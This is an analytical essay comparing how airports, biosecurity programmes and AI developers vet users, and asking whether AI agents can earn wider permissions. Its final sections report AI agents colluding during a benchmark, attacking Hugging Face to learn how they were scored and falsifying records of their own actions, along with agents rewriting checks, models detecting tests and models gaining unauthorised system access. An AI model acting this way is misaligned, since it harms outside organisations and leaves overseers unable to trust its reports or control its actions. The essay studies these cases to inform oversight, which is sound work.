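The case shows that two people can hold the same status after very different checks. There is no evidence that the traveller planned any harm on the flight, so the case isn't an example of PreCheck letting an attack get closer. New Jersey 101.5's *Felon using expedited airport security lane renews concerns* notes that GAO had already told TSA to evaluate the security of expedited screening for people it hadn't approved in advance.

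TSA defended the programme partly by pointing to the checks that remained. Officers swabbed some PreCheck passengers' hands at random for traces of explosives, and TSA used dog teams at 37 airports. These checks could have caught dangerous passengers regardless of why they had a PreCheck mark, and passengers couldn't predict from past trips whether they would be checked.

### From airports to other gates

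If applicants at any gate learn their results, a group can find out which of its members can pass. A limit on retries, such as Anthropic's seven-day wait, wouldn't stop ten accomplices from applying once each. To catch them, Anthropic would have to compare applications, much as it compared accounts to find the distillation campaigns.

Like airports, AI companies keep some checks on approved users. They monitor for misuse and refuse certain requests at every tier. These checks may be less effective than an airport search because an attack tool, unlike a bomb, which no passenger may carry, may be legitimate or criminal depending on who owns the target.

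AI companies also can't redirect saved effort as easily as TSA can. TSA can move officers to another line when it searches members less, but relaxing an AI company's safeguards for an approved security firm doesn't automatically strengthen them for everyone else. RAND's finding that lighter checks can improve security overall therefore doesn't justify such a programme by itself. The company has to show that the flaws its approved users find and fix are worth the extra risk from users it wrongly approves, or that it has used the time saved on approved users to monitor others more closely.

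## How are users vetted for dangerous biology, and does it work?

Airports can search even approved travellers for weapons, but a laboratory that studies anthrax has no equivalent check because its approved scientists handle anthrax as part of their job. Gatekeepers in biology therefore rely heavily on judging the person, and they most often ask for evidence of a link to a recognised institution.

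### What the FBI checks and what it leaves to employers

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates US laboratories that hold select agents, which are listed dangerous pathogens and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium. Nobody at a registered laboratory may access a select agent until the FBI has done a security risk assessment on them. According to the FBI's *Security Risk Assessments*, the attorney general gave the bureau this task in April 2003, under a 2002 law that followed the 2001 anthrax letters.

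The assessment is a search of records. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts compare an applicant's fingerprints and personal details with criminal, immigration, military and terrorism databases, including classified FBI files. They check whether the applicant is a "restricted person", whom the law bars from access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* says this includes fugitives, users of illegal drugs, people dishonourably discharged from the military, people who have been committed to a mental institution, and anyone convicted of or under indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison. The program may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of working for a foreign power.

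Most of these categories leave little room for judgement, so two analysts should usually reach the same answer about the same person, which isn't true of security clearances. But some have little to do with bioterrorism. The FBI can restrict an applicant for using cannabis in the past year, even in a state where it is legal. A scientist with a grudge will pass if their record is clean.

Approval lasts up to three years, and the FBI gets an automatic alert if police arrest an approved person. In July 2024 the FBI was monitoring 10,736 people this way. It had completed 88,536 assessments since the scheme began and restricted 500 people, about one for every 177 assessments.

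The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, had already noticed how rarely people failed. Its *Draft Report on Enhancing Personnel Reliability* took this as a sign that employers were screening people effectively before sending their names to the FBI. That may be right, but the failure rate would also be low if few biologists have serious convictions, or if people who expect to fail don't apply. Nor does the rate show how many of the approved people are dangerous. The board found little evidence that reliability checks can identify insider threats, people who misuse access they legitimately hold.

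The employer decides who needs access. For the most dangerous select agents, known as Tier 1, it must also judge whether each person is suitable. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* suggests confirming degrees with the university, asking former colleagues about the person's honesty and stability, and making a "whole person" assessment like the one for security clearances. Credit checks and drug tests are optional. The program also requires the employer to keep monitoring people who have access and to give staff a way to report worrying behaviour, their own or a colleague's.

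The government therefore checks databases and leaves the employer to look for signs of what a person might do. An employer is better placed to see those signs, but it also needs the person's work and may have known them for years.

### The case of Bruce Ivins

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's main biodefence laboratory in Maryland, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had worked there since 1980. He died by suicide in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so no court tested the evidence.

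Part of that evidence was genetic. Investigators traced the spores to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which Ivins had created and maintained. The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI had requested, found this link weaker than the department had stated. The results were consistent with the flask being the source but didn't prove it, because some of the shared mutations might have arisen independently. The committee also couldn't say how much skill the sender needed, or whether the work took a few days or several months. It gave no view on Ivins's guilt and didn't review the rest of the case, such as his emails and his hours in the laboratory.

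A second panel, mostly psychiatrists, studied Ivins's medical records after a federal judge authorised the work. CBS News' *Panel*, a 2011 Associated Press report, describes the findings. Ivins already had a long history of psychiatric illness when the laboratory hired him, which would have disqualified him from a Secret clearance if officials had known. He left it off his yearly medical forms, but he gave background investigators the name of a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before he was hired, and he signed several medical privacy waivers. The investigators never interviewed her or read her records. In his last months at work, many colleagues saw his health decline and didn't report it.

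These were failures of vetting whether or not Ivins sent the letters. The laboratory gave him access to anthrax for more than two decades without reading records that he had allowed it to see. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the attacks.

It is harder to say how much Ivins's psychiatric history should have counted. The panel examined him after the FBI had already blamed him, and its chairman had advised the bureau on the investigation. A commentary in The Hospitalist warns that such dual roles can bias an expert, and that Ivins's distasteful behaviour may convince some readers he was guilty. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), no panel member believed a "bioterrorist profile" exists.

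Suppose that a tenth of the 10,736 people the FBI monitors had a serious psychiatric history, and that one of them was planning an attack. Barring them all would stop the attack, but it would also remove more than 1,000 harmless people and discourage everyone else in the field from seeing a doctor. The panel's proposals were narrower. It wanted clearance applicants to sign medical waivers and investigators to follow up the warning signs they find. Both are sensible, since Ivins had supplied the name himself.

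The same investigation also shows that misleading signs can be convincing. Before the FBI settled on Ivins, it looked closely at Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same laboratory. Hatfill had once had access to the same strain of anthrax, seemed to know how an attack by post would work, and had filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax. The investigation of him became widely known in August 2002. The department later excluded him because he had never had access to the rooms where the laboratory kept the flask. The antibiotic prescriptions were consistent with treatment for an infection he had at the time.

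The FBI's risk assessment didn't exist in 2001, but it probably wouldn't have stopped Ivins if it had. He kept his access to the anthrax strain until November 2007, more than four years after the FBI began the assessments, so he presumably passed at least one. The mental health category covers people who have been committed or had a formal ruling against them, not those who have only seen a psychiatrist. The newer duties on Tier 1 employers come closer to addressing what went wrong, but they still depend on colleagues speaking up, which Ivins's colleagues didn't do.

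### Who may buy synthetic DNA

Scientists can order a particular stretch of DNA from companies that make it. This is an obvious place to vet customers, because a dangerous design on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody turns it into physical material. Companies usually compare the ordered sequence with databases of dangerous ones, and the result determines how closely they check the buyer.

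In the usual practice Carter and Butchello describe, the company checks that a customer ordering a harmless sequence belongs to an institution. If the sequence resembles part of a pathogen or toxin, the company also verifies the customer's identity, scientific background and plans. It often asks for documents about the institution and a signed approval from the institution's biosafety officer. This places little burden on most customers, but a buyer faces the strict checks only if the company recognises the sequence as dangerous.

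DNA companies don't always recognise a dangerous order. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports a test by Edison, Toner and Esvelt, who showed that a buyer could obtain DNA corresponding to controlled agents from commercial providers despite their screening. It also describes work by Wittmann and others, who found that AI design tools could produce variants of harmful proteins that screening software didn't reliably detect. Wittmann's team disclosed the problem responsibly, and revised software caught many more of the variants.

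Both results are mainly about recognizing sequences. Providers are supposed to ship to genuine research groups, so a test of the customer check needs a buyer who should fail it. GAO used shell companies of this kind to buy radioactive material. A similar test of DNA companies, using a customer with no laboratory and no legitimate project, would show much more about how well they vet people.

Chan and colleagues recommend combining customer checks with better sequence screening and records that providers can share, since one company can't see what a customer has ordered elsewhere. They also point to benchtop synthesisers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA. There may then be no outside company to check the buyer's identity or the full sequence, so the manufacturer would have to build screening into the machine.

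US policy has been moving from guidance towards requirements. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) describes a 2024 framework from the Biden administration under which providers screen orders and verify customers' identities. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for mandatory screening, with data sharing between providers and enforcement through federal research funding. Funding conditions work well on universities, which depend on grants, but they give the government little leverage over buyers who take no federal money.

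The EU AI Act's obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, expect them to push AI developers to assess biological risk more formally and consistently. The obligations apply to companies that provide models, so they don't determine which customers a DNA company should serve.

### Four levels of risk for biological AI tools

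In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative published a framework by Carter and Butchello that applies the DNA companies' approach one step earlier, to the AI tools that produce biological designs and predictions. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk and distinguishes between giving someone the full model, which they can copy and alter, and letting them use it through an API, which keeps the model on the developer's computers.

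| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will bind to other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Redesigns one harmless virus used in gene therapy so that it avoids existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
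| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Each category of user has its own checks, and each adds to the ones before.

| Category of user | What the developer checks |
|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing |
| Identifiable and legitimate | A working email address or phone number, and membership of a relevant institution or group |
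| With a reason to use the tool | Identity, by a call or government ID; a place in the scientific community, shown by publications, conferences or the employer's mission; a training module on misuse, if one exists |
| With a specific project | Grant papers, the institution's support or oversight, or confirmation from a colleague who knows the plans |

Users who access a tool through an API face the checks for the next level down because the developer can monitor what they do. Even simple monitoring can flag an unusual number of queries, and the developer can withdraw access, which it can't do once someone has downloaded the model. This is a good argument for APIs, but at level 4 it means that someone can use the most dangerous tools without showing any project documents. The developer can't take back a design it has already sent, so the lighter check is safe only if monitoring catches misuse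 before then. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of these monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

Several of the checks also offer alternatives. A user without publications can point to a company with a suitable mission, and if nothing else gives enough assurance, a "reasonable explanation" may be enough. This flexibility is deliberate, because stricter rules would shut out honest scientists at little-known institutions. But a dishonest applicant can choose the alternative that is easiest to satisfy.

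Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews with developers and biosecurity experts and on a workshop in September 2025. It represents informed opinion about what is practical, and nobody has yet measured how many dangerous users it would stop. DNA companies often require a biosafety officer's signature, but the framework doesn't, even at its highest level. Omitting it is defensible for a tool that produces only data, as long as the DNA company does its own checks later.

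### Know Your Scientist

Feldman and colleagues go further and make the institution responsible for the user. They argue that software can't reliably tell whether a new protein is dangerous, so developers should ask whether they trust the person who designed it. Their model is the know-your-customer system that banks use. The proposal has three tiers:

1. A researcher applies through their university, company or institute, which confirms who they are and vouches for the planned use. The developer keeps a list of institutions it trusts and refuses anyone on government sanctions lists.
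2. Software compares each output with known pathogens and harmful functions. If it flags something that doesn't fit the user's stated purpose, the developer can freeze the output while a person reviews it.
3. The developer looks for patterns over weeks or months, such as repeated flagged outputs. A person, not the software, decides whether to suspend access.

For example, a researcher developing an influenza vaccine would naturally produce sequences that resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer would see the stated purpose and let the work continue. The reviewer would investigate more closely if the same sequences came from someone who says they study mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

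An institution that repeatedly vouches for people who cause trouble could lose access for all its staff, and developers would share lists of those they had excluded. Independent researchers could take part if an institution sponsored them. Feldman and colleagues think developers could start immediately through their terms of service, without a new law.

The proposal assumes that affiliation is a good sign of honest intentions, and the Ivins case challenges that assumption. Ivins would have passed the first tier easily, because he worked for one of the most trusted biodefence laboratories in the world and his employer could have confirmed every detail of his research. The second tier, which compares someone's work with their stated purpose, would also have had trouble identifying him as a risk, because an anthrax researcher has a good reason to produce anthrax-related results. This comparison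 is least useful for people whose real job involves dangerous work.

The third tier might have had a better chance with Ivins. The Department of Justice counted his hours in the laboratory just before each mailing as evidence against him, and monitoring software could have recorded them. But scientists work late for many reasons, and in 2001 a reviewer would have had to pick out his late nights from everyone else's.

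Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves the insider problem, and that a well-funded state could set up a front institution. They see the scheme's main strength as deterring people who act alone. How useful this deterrence is depends on how dangerous lone actors are compared with insiders.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 people want to use a design tool to cause an outbreak. Nineteen are outsiders, and one is a trained insider with a 5 per cent chance of success. Vetting keeps out all the outsiders but admits the insider.

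| How much the tool helps outsiders | Each outsider's chance of success | Expected outbreaks without the gate | Expected outbreaks with the gate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 0.1% | 0.069 | 0.050 | 28% |
| A lot | 1% | 0.240 | 0.050 | 79% |

The gate stops 95 per cent of would-be attackers in both cases. In the first case it prevents only about a quarter of the expected harm, because affiliated people tend to have more skill and equipment, and the one attacker it admits is by far the most capable. In the second it prevents most of the harm. An affiliation check therefore becomes more useful as AI makes amateurs more capable, even though it gets no better at screening for intent.

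The evidence on how much AI helps novices is mixed. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which AI models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' success at laboratory tasks. In a 2026 study of computer-only tasks, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The laboratory study probably understates what current models can do, since they are much stronger than those of mid-2025. But novices still need physical skill, which a chatbot can't give them by itself and which someone in Ivins's position already has.

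### What AI companies ask of biologists

According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most of these safeguards apply to everybody, including users approved for Anthropic's cyber programme. OpenAI's special access programme for life scientists is an exception.

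Developers of specialised biology tools have used affiliation checks for longer. Carter and Butchello report that Google DeepMind offers anyone API access to a version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. To download the model itself, a user must show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation. EvolutionaryScale offers its protein model ESM3 through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research. The AlphaFold rule seems designed partly to protect a business, since it excludes even honest scientists at drug companies and doesn't screen out dishonest ones at universities.

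The study of AI-designed proteins that got past DNA screening produced data and tools that could help others evade screening. Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science put these behind tiered access, so that other scientists can check the work without the most sensitive parts being open to everyone.

BioTIER, a set of 542 test questions written by 15 specialists, gives an idea of what a vetted tier for general chatbots might contain. Marshall and colleagues sort the questions into three groups:

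| Group | Questions | Recommended access |
|---|---|---|
| Could contribute to a catastrophe | 249 | Nobody, except researchers who test the safeguards |
| Dual-use biomedical research | 149 | Verified scientists under institutional oversight |
| Harmless biology, including topics close to the line | 144 | Everyone |

The researchers put the questions to 52 models between April and July 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the strictest. It refused 96.4 per cent of the questions in the first two groups, but answered only 76.3 per cent of the harmless ones. Better filters could fix the mistaken refusals of harmless questions without any vetting. A vetted tier would matter for the dual-use questions in the middle group. The first group would stay closed even to a scientist with perfect credentials, which limits the damage if the wrong person is approved.

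Marshall and colleagues think such a tier is worth building but list several obstacles. Users may share their credentials or fake them, as John Kurrle and the North Korean IT workers did with his security clearance. Institutions differ in how well they supervise and monitor their staff, so the same endorsement can be much more reliable from one institution than from another. Users' intent is also still hard to verify. Marshall and colleagues note that other fields already verify users through their institutions, but that nobody has done this systematically for AI and biosecurity.

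A refused applicant can also use another model. DeepSeek-V3.1, which anyone can download, gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 questions in the first two groups. The test didn't measure whether the answers were correct, and a weaker model's advice may be wrong in ways a novice wouldn't notice. Vetting users of a leading model therefore mainly limits access to information that the best unrestricted model can't provide.

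For specialised tools, that difference may be small or absent. Chan and colleagues cite a detailed assessment of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5 per cent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. It found no correlation between how useful a tool was for misuse and how hard it was to obtain. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme can't cover open tools, because users can run them on their own computers without asking anyone for access.

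## Can an AI system earn wider permissions through test scores and good behaviour?

Test results and track records can also help determine what an AI system is allowed to do. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. At first the agent is only allowed to suggest changes to the company's code. If its suggestions are good for a month, the company might let it make changes with a programmer's approval, and later let it work alone. The model's developer makes a similar decision on a larger scale when it uses test results to decide whether to release the model to its own staff, and then to the public.

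Here too, the gatekeeper can't observe how the system will act once it has the new permissions, so it relies on test scores and records of past work. Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A test leaks when its questions or answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen without cheating, because developers train models on text from the web, where people discuss tests. A model that can solve 60 per cent of a certain kind of problem and has memorised the answers to half of a 100-question test would score about 80, from 50 remembered answers and 30 of the other 50 questions. On new questions of equal difficulty, it would score about 60.

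Test designers can make remembered answers less useful. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the independent AI evaluator METR and the research group Epoch AI, requires agents to recreate complex programs without seeing the source code and in a different programming language from the original. A model that saw the original program during training therefore can't pass by copying it. METR (2026) reports that current agents can complete tasks of this kind that would take people weeks. This result is good evidence of skill, though not of how the model will use it.

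A system can also exploit the scoring. An agent told to make a program pass its checks may rewrite the checks instead of fixing the program. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it had another AI review the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says this review exposed many cases of cheating, which a score alone would have counted as successes.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, a December 2026 commentary from SEIKOURI, describes an OpenAI experiment in which changing the stated objective of a safety test could move GPT-6.1 Sol's score by 74 points. The experiment shows that behaviour can depend strongly on how a model interprets a test's purpose, but not how often a model infers that purpose without being told. That frequency matters more to a gatekeeper who tries to keep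 the purpose hidden.

Mistaking real life for a test can be just as dangerous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the real internet. The incidents show that good behaviour can fail through somebody else's mistake when it depends on knowing what is real. The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is standard in such tests, so the incidents don't show what the released versions would have done with accurate instructions.

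### Agents that investigated their own exam

The largest documented case of AI systems trying to game a score began in July 2026. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether agents can exploit particular software flaws, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

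METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

Many of the agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible, because the flaw they were supposed to exploit didn't allow an attack. The agents had found a way to produce the answers the scorer expected, but they had also read the benchmark's published paper and inferred that the scorer would check how they got those answers. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

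The agents expected the scorer to run a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, so the answers they already had would have passed. Keeping criteria secret is supposed to make them harder to game, but here uncertainty about the scoring gave the agents a reason to investigate, and an outside company bore the consequences.

Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack started, more than 90 per cent joined in. In their reasoning, they acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but treated it as useful to the group. At least 20 per cent of the agents in METR's transcripts showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified parts of it. METR found only small trials of this tampering, and the reasoning it saw was about fooling the automated scorer rather than people. Even so, a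 gatekeeper who used the same transcripts as a track record would have been relying on partly false information.

These percentages describe only the agents that took part. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were at most 6 per cent of them. Most ordinary jobs also aren't impossible. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and agreed its questions. METR didn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training, and it couldn't run experiments on the main model involved. It had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it described as often unreliable.

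### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they act on aims their developer didn't intend. Anthropic rated this risk as low, up from "very low" in its previous report, according to a blogger's guide, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR reviewed this assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this more on the models' limited capabilities than on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from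 the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This ordering makes sense because each kind of evidence rests on different assumptions. Trusting alignment training requires assuming that good behaviour in tests will continue outside them, which is harder to justify if the model can recognise tests. Trusting safeguards requires assuming that monitoring would catch a harmful plan in time. Neither assumption is needed if the model can't carry out such a plan.

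Evidence of limited capability can mislead too. A human applicant for a skilled job wants a high score, but a model might get wider permissions by scoring low on a test of dangerous skills. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation of its report that its models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. METR used GPT-5's written reasoning to judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

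A larger problem is that the reassurance fades as models improve. In June METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still judged, partly from past trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. Companies usually want to give an agent more freedom as it becomes more capable, but they can then no longer rely on its being unable to do much harm. They shouldn't treat a clean record from when the agent lacked the ability to cause harm as a reason to give it wider permissions.

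The October review was also fairly light, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

### What an examiner can do with a copy

An examiner can restart an AI model from the same point as often as necessary, and the model will not remember the earlier attempts, whereas an investigator can surprise an applicant for a security clearance only once. The examiner can change one detail each time, such as whether the instructions mention monitoring, and see whether the behaviour changes. If a model does something harmful in 1 of every 1,000 runs of a situation, an examiner who runs it 3,000 times has a 95 per cent chance of seeing that behaviour at least once.

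Repeating a test helps only if the test scenario convincingly resembles real use. A model that detects the test on the first run will probably detect it on the next 2,999, just as repeating a polygraph tends to repeat its errors.

The examiner can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act. METR needed this reasoning to assess the agents' motives at Hugging Face, whereas the officials who studied Bruce Ivins had to infer his from emails and medical files. The agents showed little sign of trying to alter their written reasoning, even while they worked on altering the record of their actions. METR suggests this may be partly because OpenAI tries not to train models on that reasoning. If a developer rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, Goodhart's law would apply, and the reasoning would become less useful as evidence.

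Records of an AI's work can be far more complete than any employee's file, but someone still has to search them properly. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three of the four incidents. In August it discovered a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, which contained the fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Automated filters picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other incident as serious as the four. The wider search is much stronger evidence than the first scan, although it relies on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude.

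Copying also makes a wrong decision more harmful. If an agency clears 10,000 people and ten of them are spies, the other 9,990 are still loyal, but if a developer approves a model with a harmful tendency, every copy has it. A week of good behaviour from 10,000 copies is also weaker evidence than a week of good behaviour from 10,000 people, because the copies may all have the same untested weakness. The near-unanimous response of the agents on the message board shows how fast one bad idea can spread through a group of similar systems.

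### Does a record pass to the next version?

When a developer retrains a model, its behaviour may change even if its name doesn't. People also change over time, but rarely as suddenly as when a more capable version replaces a model overnight. If permissions are tied to the name, the new version keeps the access the old one earned.

Developers already use evidence from one model version to assess the next. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a stated scope. In its August 2026 report, Anthropic uses experience with earlier models as one of several arguments that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the newer ones, but warns that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

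Outside evaluators also depend on continuity between models. In September, METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on trends from earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. This is a reasonable way to judge a small update quickly. METR had published its summary for Mythos 5 twelve weeks earlier, so there was little time to build a long record from scratch.

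The following invented figures show how much depends on the chance that something changed. The old version has done a million tasks without an incident, so its incident rate is probably below 3 in a million. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the new version is just as safe, and a 10 per cent chance that retraining has left it with an incident rate of 1 in 1,000. The expected rate for the new version is then:

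0.9 × 0.000003 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

That is about 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times the limit for the old version. Almost all of it comes from the chance that retraining changed the system, so another ten million clean tasks by the old version would barely lower it. Testing what retraining altered would help much more.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. Evhub remains very worried about future models, which shows that someone can think well of current models without extending the same trust to their successors.

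### Where earned permissions make sense

The strongest argument for letting an AI system earn permissions is that the alternatives are worse. If people approve every action, they lose most of the benefit of using an agent, and they may stop reading what they approve. If a company grants full access on the first day, it does so without evidence. A record of the same version doing the same kind of task with the same tools, with every action logged, is better evidence than most employers have when they promote someone. The company can also withdraw a permission immediately.

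How much such a record should count depends on what a mistake would cost. After 3,000 actions without a failure, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The table uses invented costs to apply that limit to three kinds of action, assuming that human review costs $5 each time and would catch every mistake.

| Action | Cost of one failure | Highest expected cost per action without review | Worth ending review? |
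|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a help page | $20 | $0.02 | Yes |
| Changing code that staff can easily restore | $2,000 | $2 | Yes |
| Deleting customer records that have no backup | $5 million | $5,000 | No |

To justify ending review of the deletions, the company would need to show a failure rate below 1 in a million. That would take about 3 million deletions without a failure, and corrected help pages wouldn't count towards the total.

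The calculation also assumes that the agent will behave the same way after review ends, and a record built under review can't show that. Unlike a business with customers to keep, the agent may have little to lose from a single betrayal, especially if its developer will replace it within months.

Even for routine work, the company has to guess how bad the worst mistake could be. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) examined 25,400 coding-agent sessions at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. The costliest 1 per cent of sessions accounted for 20 per cent of the estimated cost of the agents' mistakes, and the costliest 10 per cent accounted for 57 per cent. Two statistical curves fit the data best. If there were 10,000 times as many sessions, one curve implies that the worst would typically cost about $10,000, and the other about $760,000.

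## Who is wrongly shut out, and who controls the gate?

A company that reviews a safe AI agent for too long loses some time and money, but when a gate wrongly refuses a person, the loss falls on the applicant and everyone who would have benefited from their work. A maintainer without access may leave a flaw unfixed, and a scientist may drop a project. Gatekeepers have a reason to be too strict, because they rarely learn about these losses, whereas accepting the wrong person can lead to an attack that makes the news.

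### Sound work, thin papers

An unpaid software maintainer like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils may have no company, clients or security certificates, even though many Linux systems depend on the code. Such a person can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but Red Team Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Red are closed to nearly all individuals. An independent researcher who writes exploits to prove that flaws are serious therefore has little chance of admission to either tier, however skilled they are. The companies have a reason for this rule, since an organisation can supervise its staff and has more to lose if one of them misuses the model.

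Scientists have similar problems. Carter and Butchello found in interviews that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer and poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Several interviewees wanted flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to evaluate what applicants send. An automated check might reject a researcher whose institute has no website or uses a free email service, while a person could phone the institute.

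Removing the gate wouldn't necessarily help these scientists. Carter and Butchello point out that being allowed to download a model doesn't help a laboratory that lacks the computers or expertise to run it. A version that runs on the developer's computers may reach more people, even if they have to register first. But somebody has to check the registrations, and a university group with few staff and high turnover may struggle to do so consistently for years.

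The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, faces the same problem with an AI platform it is building to speed up vaccine work. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen describe plans for stricter checks on users of the platform's riskier tools. CEPI and the World Health Organization's Africa office held a workshop on such tools in Nairobi in March 2026. Participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context, and they wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee those decisions.

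Delaying a laboratory's access can do as much harm as refusing it. CEPI aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat, so a two-week check on the laboratory would use 14 per cent of that time.

CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which may conflict with judging each case in context. One solution is to hold every applicant to the same requirements but accept different kinds of proof. For example, every laboratory might have to show that someone independent oversees its safety, but a letter from a health ministry could count as much as a university committee's approval.

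The interviews and the workshop provide informed opinions about who gets excluded, not counts of refusals. The two accounts aren't fully independent of each other, because Sarah Carter co-wrote both.

The evidence from the cyber programmes is also thin. It shows that gates and safeguards obstruct some honest people, but not how many, because the companies' rules and announcements give no refusal rates. Problems with OpenAI's verification have locked out some users. Anthropic expected to block some honest work when it released Claude Fable 5, a public model with extra safeguards, in June 2026. Its head of product management for research, Dianne Penn, said the company was being deliberately conservative and that some legitimate security requests might go to a weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*.

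### Why more proof can favour the wrong applicants

In the earlier signalling example, the honest professional gave up when access required more than 50 units of proof, the opportunist at more than 5, and the state-backed team at more than 1,667. If access is worth $5,000 to an honest outsider, such as an unpaid maintainer, and each unit costs them $2,000, they give up at more than 2.5 units.

The table shows who would still apply from an invented pool of 700 professionals, 300 outsiders, 8 opportunists and 2 state-backed teams.

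| Units of proof required | Professionals | Honest outsiders | Opportunists | State-backed teams | Dangerous share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 700 | 300 | 8 | 2 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 700 | 0 | 8 | 2 | 1.4% |
| 6 | 700 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.3% |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

Raising the requirement from 2 units to 4 makes the pool more dangerous on average, because only honest people drop out. A requirement of 6 units keeps out the opportunists, but also all 300 outsiders. At 60 units, only the state-backed teams are left.

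The exact order in which people leave depends on the invented costs, but outsiders will tend to leave early whenever proof is expensive compared with what they personally gain. The $5,000 is only what access is worth to the maintainer. Fixing a flaw might save the software's users millions, but the maintainer doesn't receive that money and can't use it to pay for certificates.

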